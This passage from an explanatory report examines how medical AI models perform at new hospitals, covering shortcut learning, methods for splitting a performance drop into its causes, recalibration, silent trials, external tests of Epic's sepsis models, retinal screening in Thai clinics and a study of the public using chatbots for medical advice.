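They also warn that a test at a new hospital can miss a shortcut that works at both places. Their networks could recognise a patient's sex, and the direction of the X-ray beam, in images from either source. If men with COVID-19 are over-represented at both hospitals, a network that relies partly on detecting men will pass the test. The best-known example of a shortcut is the chest drain, which doctors insert to treat pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). A network that detects drains will score well at any hospital that tests it on treated patients. Zech and colleagues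 point out that in an emergency department it could miss the patients it is meant to find, because they have no drain yet.

### Current imaging models

More recent models have the same weakness, but how much it hurts their performance varies a good deal. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026), which examines MedCLIP, a model trained on both X-rays and medical text, still describes the chest drain as a typical shortcut for pneumothorax. It also cites tests on four large X-ray collections in which no network design was consistently robust and the data was the main source of failure.

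The evidence is most systematic in pathology, where developers now build on foundation models, large networks pretrained on huge numbers of tissue images. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) lists staining, scanners, surgical technique and laboratory protocols as reasons slides differ between medical centres. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) checked which images each of ten such models represented as most similar. In nine of them, an image's nearest neighbours depended more on the medical centre than on the type of cancer. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that a later evaluation of 20 models found none fully robust, although those with more training data tended to do better.

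However, a model can encode which hospital an image came from without relying on that information. *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift* (Pritha, Wang and Hu, 2026) used 460 MRI examinations from three scanners to measure how easily a classifier could identify the scanner from each model's internal representation. The classifier succeeded for every model, with an AUROC between 0.857 and 0.998, but how easily the scanner could be identified did not predict how well a model performed on a scanner it had not trained on.

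Their audit also found an ordinary software fault. One of their models detected cirrhosis on a scanner called B2 with an AUROC of 0.726 when the training data included other patients from B2, but 0.171, far worse than guessing, when they left B2 out. They traced the difference to an error that had left the image of the liver empty in 115 of the 460 examinations. Training on all three scanners had probably let the model compensate for the empty images, which hid the fault from its developers.

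In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) separated how well a model ranks patients from how well its cut-offs work, more clearly than most studies do. They trained two networks, one older in design and one newer, on NIH X-rays and tested them at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Over the eight findings labelled in both datasets, the older network's average AUROC, which measures ranking, fell only from 0.857 at NIH to 0.824 at Stanford. Over ten findings, it rose from 0.829 at NIH to 0.893 in Hanoi. The likely reason is that the Hanoi labels came from the consensus of five radiologists, while software extracted the NIH labels from written reports. An apparent improvement at a new hospital may therefore reflect only more accurate labels there.

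The NIH cut-offs worked poorly at Stanford. At the NIH cut-off for edema, or fluid in the lungs, the older network detected 42.4% of the patients with edema at NIH but only 0.8% at Stanford (one of 121 patients), even though its AUROC for edema at Stanford was still above 0.82. For some other findings, sensitivity rose. A hospital that checked only AUROC would have missed these changes in sensitivity.

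DeGrave and colleagues exposed a network's shortcuts using heatmaps, which show the image regions that influence its predictions, and argued that hospitals should require such explanations before using a model. Chapagai and colleagues found that heatmaps are little help in catching individual errors. Adding them to the network's own confidence raised the AUROC for detecting wrong predictions by at most 0.011. A developer can still use heatmaps to look for a pattern across many images, but a doctor should not take a plausible heatmap as a sign that the prediction is right.

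Performance does not always drop much at another hospital. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, includes a CT model for COVID-19 and influenza whose AUROC was 0.91 internally and 0.90 elsewhere, and a commercial prostate MRI product whose AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.91. Only six studies qualified for the review, too few to show how common such results are. Still, together with the Stanford and Hanoi tests, it suggests that an imaging model often still ranks cases well at a new hospital, and that its cut-offs should be trusted less than its ranking.

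### Dividing a gap among its causes

A hospital that finds a gap needs to know which kind of shift caused it, because the remedies differ. If only P(X) has changed, *importance weighting* can predict the new error rate from the old hospital's cases. Each old case counts in proportion to how much more common such patients are at the new hospital:

estimated error = (1/n) × Σ w(xᵢ) × errorᵢ, where w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

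Here n is the number of old cases, errorᵢ is 1 if the model got case i wrong and 0 otherwise, and p(x) and q(x) are the frequencies of patients with inputs x at the old and new hospitals. Suppose a model is wrong for 10% of patients under 65 and 30% of older patients. At the old hospital, 80% of patients are under 65, so the overall error is 14%. If only 40% are under 65 at the new hospital, the younger cases get a weight of 0.5 and the older ones a weight of 3, and the estimated error is 22%. If staff then measure an error of 27%, the difference in age explains eight of the thirteen extra percentage points, and the other five have some other cause.

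The method becomes unreliable when the two populations barely overlap. If 10 of the old hospital's 1,000 patients were over 85, but half of the new hospital's are, each of those ten gets a weight of 50, and a single misdiagnosis among them moves the estimate by five percentage points. The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², is about 40 patients instead of 1,000. If the old hospital had no patients over 85, no weighting could make up for their absence.

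When a network can identify the hospital for more than 99.9% of X-rays, the two hospitals' images hardly overlap, so weights based on whole images are useless. An analyst has to use a few summary variables instead, such as age and department, and these may leave out the difference that affects the model's performance.

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, whose opening example is the Epic Sepsis Model, get around part of this by comparing hospitals only on the kinds of patients they share. Call the old population P and the new one Q, and let R_P(x) and R_Q(x) be the model's average error at each place for patients with inputs x. They define a shared population S, in which the frequency of x is proportional to p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)), so that it is high only where x is common in both. The gap then splits into three parts:

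E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P] = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + E_S[R_Q − R_P] + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q])

E means the average over the population named beside it. The first term is the drop in performance caused by moving from the old mix of patients to the shared one, and it is large if the new hospital has more of the patients on whom the model already performed poorly. The middle term compares the same kinds of patients at both hospitals, so it measures the change in P(Y|X). The last term comes from patients who were rare or absent in the old data.

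To estimate these averages, an analyst trains a classifier on equal numbers of patients from the old and new hospitals to predict which hospital each patient came from. Each patient is then weighted by the classifier's probability that they came from the other hospital. Because these weights cannot exceed one before rescaling, no rare patient gets a weight of 50. If the two hospitals have no similar patients, S is empty and this method fails too.

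Cai and colleagues give an example about employment that also applies to hospitals. They trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict whether a person has a job. It was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. Their method attributed roughly 8.4 points of the drop to three causes: 6.3 to the change in P(Y|X), 0.8 to the shift to the shared population, and 1.4 to people unlike those in West Virginia. The researchers knew the cause because they had deliberately left out education, which affects employment and differs between the states. When they included it, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

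In another test, a model trained only on people aged 25 or under was applied to people of all ages. Almost all of the drop in accuracy came from people unlike those in the training data, and collecting data on all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When the training data included some older people but too few, reweighting the existing data was enough to raise accuracy from 69% to 80%.

The method needs outcome labels from the new hospital, and it works only for metrics that average an error over patients, which rules out AUROC. It also cannot identify why P(Y|X) changed, because an unrecorded risk factor, a new treatment policy and a looser definition of pneumonia would all appear in the same term.

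Removing traces of the hospital from a model's features often helps less than expected, and a study of satellite images helps explain why. Cai and colleagues compared an ordinary classifier with one trained so that its internal features would look alike in old and new data. In the ordinary classifier, the change in features accounted for about 7.4 points of lost accuracy. The special training cut that to 1.7, but the relationship between features and outcome became less stable, which accounted for another 5.3 points, so the total loss was almost the same. Medical studies have also found limited benefits. Pritha and colleagues adjusted their liver measurements for scanner differences but saw no clear gain on a new scanner. In *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction* (2026), hiding the site from the model helped only under some shifts, whereas pretraining on unlabelled X-rays from several sites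 raised AUROC at a new site by about 0.095. Training on more varied data therefore looks more useful than hiding the site.

### What a hospital can repair

A hospital usually can't retrain a product it has bought, but it may be able to adjust the output. The simplest fix is to move the alert cut-off. Staff use local cases with known outcomes to choose a cut-off that gives the sensitivity they need. At Stanford, a lower cut-off would have caught many of the 120 edema patients missed with the imported cut-off, but it would also have caused more false alerts.

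Moving the cut-off leaves the stated risks wrong. To correct those, a hospital can recalibrate the model by fitting two numbers, a and b, to its own cases:

logit(p') = a + b × logit(p)

Here *p* is the model's predicted risk, *p'* is the corrected risk, and logit(*p*) is the log odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). Changing *a* raises or lowers all the risks together. A value of *b* below one pulls extreme predictions closer together, and a value above one spreads them out.

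Under a pure prevalence shift, b stays at one and a is the change in the log odds of the disease. If prevalence falls from 20% to 5%, the odds fall from 1/4 to 1/19, so a = ln(4/19) ≈ −1.56. A predicted risk of 50% becomes 17%. This adjustment requires no local outcome data beyond the prevalence, provided that cases and non-cases look the same as before.

Correcting the clot program from the earlier example takes both numbers. It had predicted risks of 80%, 40%, 4% and 1.2% for groups whose true rates were 40%, 20%, 2% and 0.6%. Fitting the formula to its 1,000 patients gives an a of about −1.3 and a b of about 0.8, which changes the predictions to roughly 45%, 16%, 2.1% and 0.8%. These are much closer to the true rates, but two numbers cannot match all four groups exactly. A hospital that starts treatment above a predicted risk of 30% would no longer give the drug to the 100 patients in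 the second group. If the cut-off stays at 10%, though, the program raises alerts for the same 150 patients as before, and 27% of those alerts are still correct.

AUROC also stays at 0.88. A patient with a higher predicted risk than another also has a higher logit, and multiplying both logits by the same positive b and adding the same a keeps them in that order. AUROC depends only on the order, so neither recalibration nor moving the cut-off can change it. If a model ranks patients poorly at a new hospital, it will still rank them poorly after recalibration, although its predicted risks will be well calibrated, with most of them close to the average. Improving the ranking requires new information, such as a missing input or local data for retraining the model.

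The argument requires b to be above zero. On scanner B2, the liver model had an AUROC of 0.171, and a negative b would have raised it to 0.829 by reversing the order of the patients. But the empty images would have remained, and once a software update fixed them, the negative b would have reversed a good ranking.

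## Testing a model at new hospitals

A hospital needs local cases with known outcomes to find out whether a model needs adjusting, and then to recalibrate it or move its cut-off. It can get those cases by running the model on old records, or by running it on live data and hiding the output from staff. Old records are quicker to use and live data is more realistic, so a careful hospital tests on old records first and then on live data.

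### Old records, then live data

*External validation* tests a finished model on data from a place or period not used to build it. In the usual, retrospective form, an analyst uses past patients' records to reconstruct the inputs the model would have received, then runs the model on them. The records also contain the outcomes, so the analyst can calculate sensitivity, specificity, PPV, AUROC and calibration within weeks, without putting patients at risk.

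But old records differ from what a live model receives. If a laboratory corrects a result the next day, the archive may hold only the corrected value, and a diagnosis that a doctor entered at discharge may appear to have been there all along. The test then gives the model information it would lack in use. A retrospective test also can't measure how well the system runs. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* reports that Duke University Hospital's sepsis software, Sepsis Watch, was up for 99.34% of a six-month pilot, which means it was down for about 29 hours.

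In a *silent trial*, or shadow deployment, the model receives live data and stores its predictions where staff cannot see them. Some months later, the analyst compares the predictions with what happened to the patients. This comparison includes errors caused by late results and broken data feeds, which would also occur in use. The analyst can also count how many alerts each ward would have received. Because staff don't see the alerts, the alerts can't change the outcomes, but the trial also can't show whether doctors would notice an alert, believe it or respond usefully.

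Either kind of test needs enough cases. To estimate sensitivity to within a margin d, with a 95% interval, a hospital needs roughly

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

patients who have the disease, where p is the sensitivity it expects. For the clot program from the earlier example, p is 0.80. With a margin of five percentage points, n is 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025, or 246 patients with clots. Only one patient in 20 had a clot, so the hospital would have to follow about 4,920 patients, not the 1,000 it studied. Halving the margin would take four times as many. A hospital with no idea what sensitivity to expect can set p to 0.5, which gives the largest answer, 385 cases.

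### The Epic Sepsis Model in Michigan

The best-documented case of a model performing worse than expected at a new hospital involves sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. About one in three patients who die in a US hospital has sepsis. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs are vague. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose electronic record software serves 54% of US patients by its chief executive's count, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 several times an hour. Each hospital chooses the score at which the software alerts staff. Epic built the model from 405,000 patient encounters at three health care organisations and reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. Hundreds of hospitals began using it.

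In 2021 Andrew Wong and other researchers at the University of Michigan published a test on 38,455 hospital stays there. The AUROC was 0.63 (95% interval 0.62 to 0.64), between 0.13 and 0.20 below Epic's range. Tech Brew (2021) reported this as a model that is "only correct 63% of the time", which mistakes AUROC for accuracy. As its alert cut-off, Michigan used a score of 6, inside the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommended, with these results:

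| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| All | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model raised alerts for 18% of all stays but missed two-thirds of sepsis cases (a sensitivity of 33%). Only 12% of the stays it flagged involved sepsis (the PPV). According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a doctor who examined each flagged patient only once would see eight patients to find one with sepsis.

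Many of those patients would have been treated anyway. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not given antibiotics in time, and these are the patients an alert might have helped. In total, the model flagged about 38 patients for each one in this group.

Epic rejected the findings. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company objected that the researchers had tested a hypothetical set-up without the tuning that a hospital should do first. It said their cut-off suited a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that ward doctors and nurses would use a higher one. It also said the hospital might otherwise have missed the 183 patients. According to Healthcare Innovation, Epic also cited a sample of 11,500 patients in which hospitals using the system had 4% lower sepsis mortality.

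The complaint about the cut-off applies to the PPV and the number of alerts, but not to the AUROC, which is the same at every cut-off. Local tuning could not have improved the AUROC much either, because this version's coefficients were fixed. A higher cut-off also had drawbacks in a study of five hospitals described by EHRIntelligence. Scores of 8 to 10 gave fewer false alerts, but the model then missed a larger share of true cases than older bedside scoring rules did, and its alerts came later. Epic's point about the 183 patients is stronger. A hospital with a dedicated team might reasonably examine 38 patients to reach one whose treatment would have come late, but a ward with two nurses on duty at night probably could not.

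### When does sepsis begin?

Much of the disagreement came from the outcome label. Epic had counted patients as having sepsis if hospitals billed for it, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The Michigan researchers used clinical criteria closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and counted only scores from before a patient met those criteria. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic "isn't wrong in their analysis" and that the two sides defined sepsis and its timing differently.

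The two AUROCs therefore do not measure exactly the same thing, and the difference between them is not purely a difference in performance. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites another hospital's test of the same version, which used diagnosis codes to define sepsis and found an AUROC of 0.83, the top of Epic's range. But hospitals bought the model to warn them of sepsis, and the Michigan definition is closer to that purpose. Singh told a reporter that a model trained on when clinicians intervened is "essentially trying to predict what physicians are already doing".

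A silent trial at the nine hospitals of the Mass General Brigham system shows how far the definition alone can move the result. Dutta and colleagues, who ran it, scored the second version of Epic's model on the same 198,494 encounters against three standard definitions:

| Definition | Main use | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | US hospital quality reporting | 1.2% | 0.94 |
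| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 2.9% | 0.89 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 |

Differences in patients or software do not explain the spread of 0.09, which is more than half of the smallest gap that Michigan found. Before comparing its own result with a maker's, a hospital should therefore ask which definition and cutoff time the maker used.

### Counting only the early predictions

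Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, studied the timing directly. They assigned each of 77,582 stays at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis, the highest score the model had produced up to a cutoff time, and then moved the cutoff earlier.

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
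| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The signs of treatment were orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, which doctors use when they suspect sepsis. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, at least one such order came before the patient met the criteria. The model also took antibiotics as an input, so a score could rise because a doctor already suspected sepsis, and the alert would then give that doctor no new information. Statisticians call this *label leakage*. Jenna Wiens, who led the work, says in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that the data probably encode clinicians' suspicion unintentionally.

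Leakage explains only part of the fall from 0.62 to 0.47, because predicting earlier is also harder. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no information about doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell too, from 0.60 to 0.51. If the harder task lowered both models' AUROC equally, it accounts for about 0.09 of the 0.15 fall, and the reliance on doctors' actions accounts for about 0.06.

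The method may also have understated both models' performance. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours, while the median stay for other patients was 86 hours. A patient who stays longer receives more scores, and the highest of 250 scores will tend to exceed the highest of 15 even if the two patients are equally ill. This could explain why the AUROC was slightly below chance. But even with some allowance for this effect, the first version gave doctors little or no warning that they did not already have.

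In response, an Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that hospitals using the model had cut the odds of dying from sepsis by 44% and given antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner. If those effects on patients are real, they matter more than any AUROC. Dutta and colleagues doubt the 44%, which comes from a comparison of one hospital before and after it introduced the alert. The comparison used billing codes to identify sepsis, and staff on the lookout for sepsis may have recorded more mild cases, which would lower the death rate without saving anyone. Kamran and colleagues cite a study that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics.

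### Differences among hospitals

Michigan is a large academic hospital with very sick patients, so its result might have been unusually bad. A later study tested the first version at nine hospitals, on more than 800,000 encounters between January 2020 and June 2022. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse where sepsis was more common, where more patients had several illnesses at once, and where more had cancer. This is probably because sepsis is harder to tell apart from a very sick patient's other problems.

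Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, obtained the separate results. AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across the nine hospitals. It was 0.54 and 0.56 at the two where 12% of encounters involved sepsis, and 0.72 at the two with the lowest rates, 4.0% and 4.8%. The correlation between sepsis rate and AUROC is about −0.8, but only about −0.2 without the two hospitals at 12%. One hospital with a middling rate of 6.5% had an AUROC of only 0.60. A high sepsis rate is a warning sign, but a hospital can't use it to predict its own AUROC with any confidence.

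None of the nine results reached the low end of Epic's range, so Michigan was probably not just an unlucky choice. The difference in sepsis definitions may have lowered these results too, however.

The mix of patients within a hospital has a similar effect. At Mass General Brigham, the second version's AUROC was 0.89 over all encounters but 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. About 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that did not lead to admission. Hardly any of those patients had sepsis, and many were easy to rank below the patients who did. Including them in a test will therefore give the same model a higher AUROC than testing it only on inpatients at the same hospital.

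Even the same cut-off works differently from place to place. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested the first version in the emergency departments of two county hospitals in Houston, using the same score of 6 as Michigan. Over 145,885 encounters, its sensitivity for sepsis within six hours was 14.7% and its specificity was 95.3%. For Michigan's inpatients, measured over the whole stay, the figures were 33% and 83%. The shorter time limit accounts for some of the difference in sensitivity. A hospital that copied the cut-off from either place would still not have known how well it would work for its own patients.

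### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in late 2022. It uses a different algorithm, built from a large set of decision trees, and each hospital can train it on its own records before switching it on. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems that had each trained it locally. To compare results across the health systems, the researchers found the cut-off at each one that gave a sensitivity of 60%.

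| Health system | AUROC | Cut-off for 60% sensitivity | PPV | Sepsis cases left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory (Georgia) | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth (Ohio) | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 from its own tests, so this time there was almost no gap between Epic's figures and the results at Michigan, and none at the other three hospitals. The first version, which the hospitals kept running in the background, scored 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. The leakage also looks much smaller. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the new version's AUROC was still between 0.80 and 0.90.

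The last column of the table leaves out some sepsis patients. The new version's scores are unreliable in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, and Epic advises hospitals to ignore them, so the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. At Michigan these were 30% of all sepsis cases, and counting them as missed would lower the sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%. Excluding them is defensible, since no early warning is possible for someone who arrives with sepsis, but a hospital manager who reads "60%" will probably assume it covers every sepsis case.

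Most alerts were still false, even though the PPVs in the table are raised by counting each patient once and accepting sepsis at any later time in the stay. Staff who want to know whether a patient will develop sepsis within the next 12 hours would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each true case. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a 2026 preprint on the same version at Tufts, reports an AUROC of 0.86 with one score per patient and 0.62 with every score counted separately. The PPV fell from 14.5% to 4%. The per-patient figures suit a hospital that wants a watch list of patients, while a nurse looking at one score in the middle of a shift needs the per-score figures.

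Wong and colleagues ran their test after the new version had gone live, which could have inflated its measured accuracy. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and the study's definition of sepsis counts those orders as evidence of infection. A silent trial of both versions would have avoided this problem, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. A large distortion is unlikely, because sepsis rates stayed about the same after the switch, and the silent trial at Mass General Brigham, where no clinician saw a score, found a similar AUROC of 0.89 for the same definition of sepsis.

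At a cut-off of 9, the model in that trial would have caught 82% of sepsis cases, with a median of 3.4 hours' warning, but it would also have flagged 21% of all encounters. Only 11% of the flagged patients developed sepsis. Counting only scores from before the first lactate test lowered the AUROC to 0.75, which is a sign of leakage, although counting only scores from before an order for blood cultures or antibiotics did not lower it.

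Wong and colleagues report that in August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations still used the first version, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second.

### The wider record

The sepsis model is one of several that Epic sells. Patel and colleagues gathered 22 studies of these models, covering 34 sites and over 2.3 million patients, and pooled the results for five of them.

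| What the tool predicts | Studies | Pooled AUROC | Epic's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 7 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Sepsis (first version) | 3 | 0.65 | 0.76–0.83 |
| Unplanned readmission | 5 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Death within a set period | 3 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Missed appointments | 2 | 0.62 | 0.77 |

Every pooled figure is lower than Epic's, though the deterioration tool's is only very slightly lower. The size of the other gaps is less certain than the table suggests. Nine of the eleven sepsis results come from the nine-hospital study, and the other two come from Michigan over partly the same months, so the row covers only ten hospitals. Two of the three studies on death covered only cancer patients, and the third, on people aged 65 and over, found an AUROC of 0.82. One of the readmission studies followed only patients receiving intravenous antibiotics outside hospital, and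 its AUROC was 0.51. These results don't separate how well a tool works at a new site from how well it works on a narrower group of patients.

The results also varied far more than chance would produce, so a pooled average poorly predicts results at any one hospital. Patel and colleagues advise hospitals to run a tool silently before using it, and to budget for local tests and continued monitoring. In a statement reported by Vaidya, Epic replied that most of the studies concerned its first-generation models, and that its current sepsis model allows local training. The results for the second version support Epic on this point. They also support Patel and colleagues' advice, because the four systems that had trained it locally still needed cut-offs from 14 to 37.

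Epic's first sepsis model lost more AUROC at new hospitals than most models do. Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues (2025), in *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, reviewed intensive-care models from many developers and found that AUROC was 0.037 lower on average in external data. In about half of the studies it fell by more than 0.05, so the drop in the other half must have averaged less than about 0.025, and some models may have lost nothing. A model's drop at a new hospital is therefore likely to be larger or smaller than the average of about 0.04.

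Fewer tests of sepsis models resemble real use than the number of publications suggests. Lee, Won and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults*, note that most of the evidence is retrospective and that researchers often reuse the same public datasets. Testing another model on one of those datasets does not test it at a new hospital in any useful sense. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data*, a 2026 review, found eight suitable studies among 346 records, and these differed too much in patients, sepsis definitions and metrics to pool.

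Sepsis Watch is a more encouraging example. Duke built it for its own emergency department, and *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* cautioned in 2020 that one centre's experience might not carry over to others. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) then tested the model on 205,005 encounters in four emergency departments at Summa Health, a community health system. Wong and colleagues, who cite that test, describe the second Epic version's AUROC as generally lower than the one reported for Sepsis Watch. A model built at a university hospital can therefore rank patients well in community hospitals too.

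However, Duke and Summa both used the model on emergency patients, so the intended use stayed much the same even though the hospitals changed. AUROCs are also high in emergency departments because so many patients there are plainly not septic. The test is good evidence for using Sepsis Watch in other emergency departments, but weak evidence for using it on a cancer ward.

### Can small hospitals test for themselves?

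Wong and colleagues, Patel and colleagues, and Epic itself recommend that each hospital test a model locally. The differences among hospitals are a strong reason to do so, but small hospitals have too few patients for such a test.

Two of the hospitals in the Mass General Brigham trial were critical access hospitals, a US category for small, mostly rural hospitals. Together they had 102 sepsis cases in 11,215 encounters over five and a half months. A hospital needs 369 cases to measure a sensitivity of about 60% to within five percentage points, which would take more than three years at the average rate of these two. Epic recommends at least 35,000 encounters to train the second version locally, according to Patel and colleagues. Collecting those would take almost three years, and by then the software, and perhaps the patients, would have changed.

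Small hospitals could instead pool their tests through a hospital network, a university or a shared testing laboratory. Mass General Brigham in effect did this with one model trained on about 250,000 encounters from its whole system. The model's AUROC at the two small hospitals was 0.89 (95% interval 0.86 to 0.92), the same as overall, which neither hospital could have established alone.

Pooled results can hide differences between hospitals. In the nine-hospital study, AUROCs ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, even though those hospitals also belonged to one network. A shared test would help a small hospital only if it reported results separately for different kinds of hospitals, so that the small hospital could look up those with similar patients. Even then, the small hospital would be unsure which cut-off to use.

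A small hospital can check part of this itself, because alerts accumulate faster than cases. Suppose the second version had the same sensitivity and specificity at one of the two small hospitals as at MetroHealth, 60% and 96%. With sepsis in 0.9% of encounters, staff would get about three alerts every two days, and 12% of them would be correct. Estimating that PPV to within five points takes about 160 alerts, or three and a half months. If only 3% were correct, or if ten alerts arrived each day, the hospital would know the shared figures did not apply to it. Reviewing alerts misses every patient with sepsis who never triggered one, so the hospital would still have to rely on the pooled test for sensitivity.

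## How users and working conditions change the result

A silent trial tests only the model's output, so a model can pass it and still leave patients no better off once a hospital starts using it. The results in use depend on cameras, internet connections, nurses' time and patients' choices, few of which the maker controls.

### Five steps to a benefit

A screening program helps a patient only if staff capture a usable input, the model produces a correct output, the user understands and believes it, someone acts on it, and the action improves the patient's health. The share of patients who benefit is the product of the success rates at these five steps, with each rate measured only among patients who got through the earlier steps.

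Suppose 1,000 people with a treatable eye disease come to a group of clinics, and every step succeeds 90% of the time. (These figures are invented.)

| Step | Success rate | Patients left |
|---|---|---|
| The photograph is good enough to grade | 90% | 900 |
| The program flags the disease | 90% | 810 |
| The nurse accepts the result and refers the patient | 90% | 729 |
| The patient goes to the specialist | 90% | 656 |
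| Treatment saves the patient's sight | 90% | 590 |

Since 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.59, 41% of the patients get no benefit, even though the model has the 90% sensitivity its maker promised. A model that never missed a case would raise the number helped from 590 to 656 per 1,000. Getting every referred patient to the specialist would help just as many, and paying for transport may be cheaper than improving the model.

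The calculation can make a tool look worse than it is, because patients missed at one step may still get treatment. For example, a clinic can send everyone with a bad photograph to a specialist, who can find the disease in those patients, though many of the appointments will be unnecessary. The calculation can also make a tool look better than it is, because some of the 590 would have kept their sight anyway after an eye doctor found the disease. If the clinics were already saving the sight of 500 of the 1,000, the program's benefit is 90 people. The only way to measure that benefit is to compare these patients with similar patients who did not get the tool.

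### Retinal screening in Thai clinics

Google's program for detecting diabetic retinopathy is an early example of problems in the steps around the model. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) compared an algorithm with human graders on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme. All of those images were gradable, so the comparison did not cover the earlier step of getting a gradable image.

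For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics. The fieldwork took place in Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai provinces, in partnership with the health ministry, according to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*. Before the system was introduced, a nurse assessed each eye photograph and then sent it to an ophthalmologist. Beede and colleagues report that nurses differed in how well they could read the images, so a program that gave consistent answers on the spot was appealing.

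Some clinics could not darken the room where nurses took the photographs, and poor light spoiled images. The program rejected images below its quality standard, a sensible precaution because a guess from a dim photograph could miss disease. But patients whose images it rejected then had to see a specialist, even if the nurse thought the eye looked healthy, and some had to make a long trip to another hospital. The program also analysed images over the internet, so a slow connection held up the queue.

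A stricter image-quality standard usually improves accuracy on the images the program accepts, but more patients leave without a result. Accuracy figures don't show this trade-off. In the IDx-DR trial, trained operators obtained gradable images from 96.1% of participants, but a busy clinic with a bright room can't count on matching that figure.

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* followed 7,651 patients in the Thai national programme between December 2018 and March 2020 and found that the model detected sight-threatening retinopathy with 94.7% accuracy. The programme referred 2,412 of the patients (31.5%) for reasons including diabetic eye disease, ungradable images and poor eyesight. Regional specialists also checked every image as a safety measure, so the study gives good evidence about the model's output but much weaker evidence about what would happen to patients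 in a clinic without those specialists.

### Members of the public using chatbots

With a chatbot, the patient supplies the input, reads the output and decides what to do. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested how well this works in a randomised study of 1,298 adults in the UK (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, 2026). Doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right response to each, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Participants imagined themselves in a scenario, chose a response and named the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers assigned them to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website. Each of the four groups gave 600 answers.

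| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right response |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group | At most about 48% | No significant difference from people using the models |

The 48% comes from the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition, which were 1.76 times those of the people using models. On this question, people using models therefore did worse than people without them.

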